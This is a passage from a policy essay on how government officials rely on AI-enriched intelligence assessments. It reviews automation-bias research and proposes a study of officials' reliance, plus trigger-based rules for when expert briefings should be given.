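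Sixteen officials who each judged four weak assessments would make 64 judgements. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between judgements by the same official, these would be equivalent to 40 independent judgements, too few to detect anything but a very large change. Recruiting students instead would provide enough participants, but it would create a worse problem, because their results may not apply to officials. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, and they doubt that such results represent the decisions of people with real expertise and stakes.

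The Hawthorne effect, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledged in their own exercise, makes poor results more informative than good ones. Officials who miss serious errors while researchers watch them probably miss at least as many at their desks, but those who catch the errors may have been more careful than usual because they were being watched. Request logs are less affected, because officials soon forget about a log that their office keeps anyway.

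Measures that need the right answer, including RAIR, RSR and the losses that Guo and colleagues define, are hard to use when outcomes are known late. *In Search of Verifiability* suggests a partial solution by distinguishing two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person had good reason at the time to expect the AI to do better than they would. The paper gives the example of two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by the outcome standard the lender was right to follow the advice once and wrong to follow it again. A minister's reliance can likewise be judged by what was known when the decision was made, without waiting to learn whether the assessment was right. Strategy-grading still requires an estimate of how reliable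 the system is, which can come from old cases with known answers.

These objections weaken the pattern of requests and the exercises with seeded errors least. The request records cover real decisions but reveal little about what officials would notice. The exercises test this directly, though not under ordinary conditions. The questions about limits are a useful supplement. Track records remain essential for judging the system, but they accumulate too slowly to give an early warning about difficult attributions. Randomly restored briefings are practical for routine decisions and in exercises, but a government that must decide the same night whether to authorise a strike will not hold an extra meeting because the decision was randomly selected for one.

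### A feasible study

A study of 40 senior officials over 18 months could combine the most practical tests. Hughes and colleagues define a strategic decision-maker as anyone whose contribution materially affects the outcome, so the researchers could recruit directors general and other senior civil servants, as well as any willing ministers. Each participant would attend three sessions of up to two hours, at the start, after nine months and at the end.

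In each session, the official would read 12 short assessments based on old cases with known outcomes, with the names and places changed. Four would rest on weak AI output and contain a clue to the weakness. The official would record a provisional decision, choose whether to hear a five-minute briefing and then make a final decision. This adds a choice about assurance to the method that Kahn and colleagues used with the West Point cadets. Officials who asked for fewer briefings would finish sooner, so they would have a reason to decline. The briefing would still take place in a randomly chosen quarter of the cases where an official declined it.

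Schemmer and colleagues warn of a drawback to recording a provisional decision: people who have already worked through a question alone may rely on AI less than they otherwise would. Since every session would use the same procedure, this should distort the trend in reliance less than the level.

The main result would be the change in the hit rate between the first session and the last. Forty officials would judge a total of 160 weak assessments per session, equivalent to about 100 independent judgements if the correlation is again 0.2. That gives a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, or roughly 80 per cent if eight officials drop out. The study would probably miss a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, which would take nearly 300 independent judgements per session to detect reliably.

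Before the last session, the researchers would tell half of the officials, chosen at random, that a new and untested model had replaced the classifier. If the officials' confidence is justified, those told about the replacement should ask for more briefings than those who believe the model is unchanged. Another 16 officials would attend only the last session, after the same 18 months of ordinary work with AI-enriched intelligence. If they caught far more errors than the regular participants, the regulars had probably grown tired of the exercise rather than complacent about AI, though with a group of 16 the researchers could detect only a large difference.

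Meanwhile, a technical reviewer would rate the AI output behind live assessments as weak or sound on the day they were issued, and the researchers would match the ratings to the participants' real requests for briefings. If requests fell but the hit rate held steady, both in the exercise and at work, the officials would have become more selective, like office A. If the hit rate fell too, the researchers would use d′ to tell whether the officials had become worse at recognising weak output or just less willing to ask about it. The sessions would take at most 272 hours of officials' time, and less if the officials turned down most of the briefings.

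## When briefings can stop, and what should bring them back

An expert briefing informs the official about the system's performance and limits, and having a specialist in the room gives people an occasion to voice doubts. The briefing also leaves a record of who knew what before the decision. Finally, it reassures people, which is helpful if the system deserves confidence but harmful if it does not.

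These jobs need not all end together. Hughes and colleagues propose several other safeguards, each of which could take over part of the work.

| Safeguard | Informing | Prompting challenge | Recording | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Shows that the system meets minimum standards | No | What the testers found | Strongly |
| Technical annex | In detail, if anyone reads it | Only for readers who understand it | What the official could have read | A little |
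| Label | Only that AI played a part | Weakly | That the official had notice | No |
| Analyst's sign-off | Through the confidence rating | Among analysts, before the product is finished | What the analyst accepted | Strongly |

Accreditation could replace most of the technical explanation. Hughes and colleagues want a central programme to confirm that each system meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency. Teams within each organisation would then approve a system for a specific problem, and the programme would accredit those teams' methods. The local approval matters more to a minister because it covers the kind of question being asked. If both approvals are current, the briefer can say so in one sentence instead of spending ten minutes explaining how the system was tested.

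An annex helps only if someone chooses to read it. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its automated steering. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and a written summary that drivers could skip. Videos suggest that drivers found the instructions easy to ignore. But ministers have private secretaries who can read an annex for them.

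An analyst's sign-off covers the judgement but not how a minister uses it. Suppose an analyst approves an assessment that a foreign state probably runs a set of false accounts, expecting it to prompt an investigation. The foreign secretary then proposes to expel diplomats based on it. Nobody has made a technical mistake, but the evidence may be too weak for the new purpose. A conversation close to the decision can catch this problem, which none of the four safeguards can reliably detect.

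### Warnings and experience of failure

A briefing mostly tells officials that a system can fail, but people who have only been told this may do much worse than people who have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard in training that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half also saw it miss two faults out of ten.

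When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to respond in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen it fail. The groups were tiny (18 per cent is two people out of 11), but the difference was statistically significant. By the second miss the difference had almost disappeared, presumably because the other students had learned from the first. A minister might never find out that a classifier had missed something, and so might never learn from the miss.

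The training also had a narrow effect. Students who had seen missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, and the groups barely differed. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong, which is strong automation bias. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. An exercise for ministers should therefore include both a classifier that attributes a campaign to the wrong state and one that misses a campaign altogether.

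Teaching people about automation bias helps somewhat. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 144 students in a flight simulation where an aid gave six wrong instructions. The students could see gauges that contradicted the aid and knew the gauges were always accurate. Those told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six, those told they must verify them followed 3.31, and those taught about automation bias followed 2.59. Only the teaching about automation bias produced a significant improvement. None of the instruction reduced errors of omission.

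Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this made no difference, and neither did having a second crew member. A standard caution printed on every AI-enriched assessment might have just as little effect.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Skitka's result is consistent with this, since the best-taught students made a third fewer errors of commission but still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Training is worth having, but it does not replace other checks.

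### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment in which 199 online workers had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some workers saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

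When the AI was wrong, workers followed its advice 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent of the time if they faced one of the obstacles. The obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works best. They also only partly offset the harm from wrong advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, 8 per cent of workers who saw the advice immediately found the right ingredient, compared with 27 per cent of those who faced an obstacle and 49 per cent of those who had no AI.

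Across all questions, the obstacles barely changed how often workers found the right ingredient (57 and 56 per cent). Since the AI was right three times in four, these figures imply that the obstacles reduced correct answers from about 72 to about 67 per cent when its advice was good. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, and people reacted the same way to a better system, the obstacles would do more harm than good once the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. Obstacles of this kind suit unreliable systems and difficult questions, and could be a nuisance elsewhere.

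Analysts could use the method by writing down their own judgement before opening an AI draft. This might protect them from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or claim they see. Hughes and colleagues list anchoring among the risks of AI in assessment. Ministers would struggle to do the same, because the assessment is usually the first evidence they see. They could still record what they intend to do, and what would change their minds, before the specialist speaks.

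People may dislike obstacles meant to reduce over-reliance. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that users gave their lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* supports this only weakly, since workers found the designs with obstacles significantly more complex but did not like them significantly less. Even so, low attendance or poor feedback would not show that a briefing had failed to improve decisions.

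### Explanations and accountability

Explanations are the remedy closest to what a specialist does in a briefing, but the evidence for them is poor. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or even too simple may reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Many ministers fit that description. Having people verify the output themselves seems to help more.

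In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a game and a mock radiology exercise. People who received explanations showed no less automation bias, and sometimes more, but they finished sooner and were often more accurate. An official who hears why a classifier flagged some accounts may well decide faster and better on average without getting better at noticing when the classifier is wrong. A specialist should therefore spend less of the briefing on how the system works and more on what would show that the particular output is mistaken.

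Holding people accountable for accuracy has produced mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in *Automation bias*, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people.

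This suggests that recording who attended a briefing will not by itself make officials vigilant. Recording their reasons for relying on the AI output might do more, because they would have to think about why they were relying on it. Those reasons would also help a later inquiry, which would otherwise have evidence only that a minister had been warned.

The students, online workers and pilots in these experiments had very different jobs from ministers, so the effect sizes are a weak guide to what would happen in Whitehall.

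### Marking and auditing AI's influence

In June 2026 an academic at the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it helps to frame the problem and form hypotheses as well as process data. She wants intelligence organisations to mark which contributions came from AI and describe the prompts that produced them. She also wants them to require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, and to use several AI models alongside human judgement so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer. She proposes that analysts learn about AI's limitations, and that organisations use audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews to examine when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

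These are one author's recommendations, and the article reports no test of them. Her argument also points to a weakness in marking. Suppose an analyst asks a model which states might be behind a set of false accounts, and it suggests four. The analyst investigates those four and writes every word of the assessment. A label on the text would show no AI contribution, even though the model's answer may be why nobody considered a fifth state. A log of the prompts and answers would reveal this, so auditing AI's influence is probably more useful than labelling sentences.

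Audits could also supply a list of the system's actual mistakes, which is what a briefing most needs. Reviewers should examine a random sample of judgements as well as the known failures, to find errors that nobody noticed. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, which is doubtful when they have learned from much the same material.

### Briefings on request, always or by trigger

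Hughes and colleagues recommend guidance on when to offer briefings but do not say what that guidance should contain. A government could wait for officials to ask, brief them every time, or set conditions that trigger a briefing whether or not they want one.

Suppose a government receives 400 AI-enriched assessments a year, of which 20 are weak. A briefing on a weak assessment has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the problem, and a briefing on a sound one has a 2 per cent chance of frightening officials into rejecting it. If every assessment gets a briefing, officials are half as attentive, and both chances halve.

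| Policy | Briefings | Weak assessments covered | Weak assessments exposed | Sound assessments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, discerning officials | 40 | 16 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| On request, complacent officials | 40 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Always | 400 | 20 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| By trigger | 60 | 15 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

Briefings on request work best if officials are discerning and worst if they are complacent. The policy therefore works well only if officials' confidence is justified, and the government does not know whether it is. Briefings prompted by triggers work slightly worse than those requested by discerning officials, but they depend much less on how officials feel about AI.

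Briefing officials every time avoids that problem but takes much longer. With six people in each 15-minute session, 400 briefings would take 600 hours of their time a year, compared with 90 hours for the triggers. The assumption that attention would halve is a guess, and in this example universal briefings would expose more weak assessments than triggers if their chance of success stayed above 45 per cent. But people tire of repeated prompts, as Anthropic's professional testers did when they approved more dangerous commands later in a session, and a minister who hears the same caveats every week will probably stop listening.

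Frequent warnings can also cause officials to discard good intelligence. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and took its errors too seriously. Skitka found the same in another of her experiments, where students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Lowering officials' general opinion of a system might therefore lead them to reject sound intelligence without protecting them from the system's mistakes.

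Some systems perform too poorly for any briefing to make up for it. The same paper cites an estimate that automation less than 70 to 75 per cent reliable may leave people worse off than no automation. The threshold will vary with the task, but a classifier that needs a severe warning every time probably should not contribute to high-stakes assessments.

### Setting the triggers

Four triggers would cover most of the changes that make an official's past experience a poor guide.

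| Trigger | A briefing is due when | Briefings can stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The decision could lead to military action, sanctions or a public accusation | The decision is less serious |
| New model | Someone has replaced or retrained the system | Tests of the new version are satisfactory and officials know the results |
| New kind of question | The language, country or task differs from those in the tests | The system has a good scored record on such questions |
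| Lack of corroboration | No independent evidence that people can interpret supports the AI output | Such evidence arrives |

The stakes trigger should stay in force however well the system performs. When an error could lead to war, even a small chance of catching one will usually justify a few minutes' conversation. The conversation can get shorter as the system's record improves. In an emergency, it could be a phone call in which a specialist says whether anyone has tested this version on this kind of question, and what would show that it was wrong.

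Corroboration needs a strict definition. Two AI systems that read the same posts are not independent, and neither are two reports that trace back to one agent. If a loose definition counts such cases as corroboration, this trigger will fail when officials most need it.

The office that applies the triggers should be separate from both the officials who receive the briefings and the team that runs the AI system. Officials who feel comfortable may see no need for a briefing, and the team has an incentive to call a major update a minor one. The JIO could do the job if every AI-enriched product carried a label giving the model's version, the date and scope of its last test, and the sources that corroborate its output. The label would be more useful to the person scheduling briefings than to the minister, who could reasonably ignore it.

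If developers update a model every fortnight, the new-model trigger will prompt briefings so often that they become routine again, so small updates that pass a standard test should need only a written note. A system can also get worse without an update, so test results should expire after a fixed period, and an expired test should be treated like a new model. New ministers need a briefing too. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use automated systems. A short induction that includes examples of real failures would be a modest version of this for ministers.

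A trigger based on assessments cannot respond when a classifier flags nothing. Reviewers could instead check every few months what the system might have missed and whether other sources had picked it up.

Under this policy, briefings would stop and start several times in the life of one system. Suppose a classifier for false accounts enters service in January. Officials receive a briefing with each assessment until June, when the classifier's scored record on Russian-language material is good enough for routine decisions. In September its developers retrain it, and briefings resume for three weeks while testers confirm that its accuracy has held. In November it flags a network in a language nobody has tested it on, and no other source supports the finding. The foreign secretary gets a briefing on this finding, despite having used the system all year, feeling comfortable with it and not having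 asked for one.
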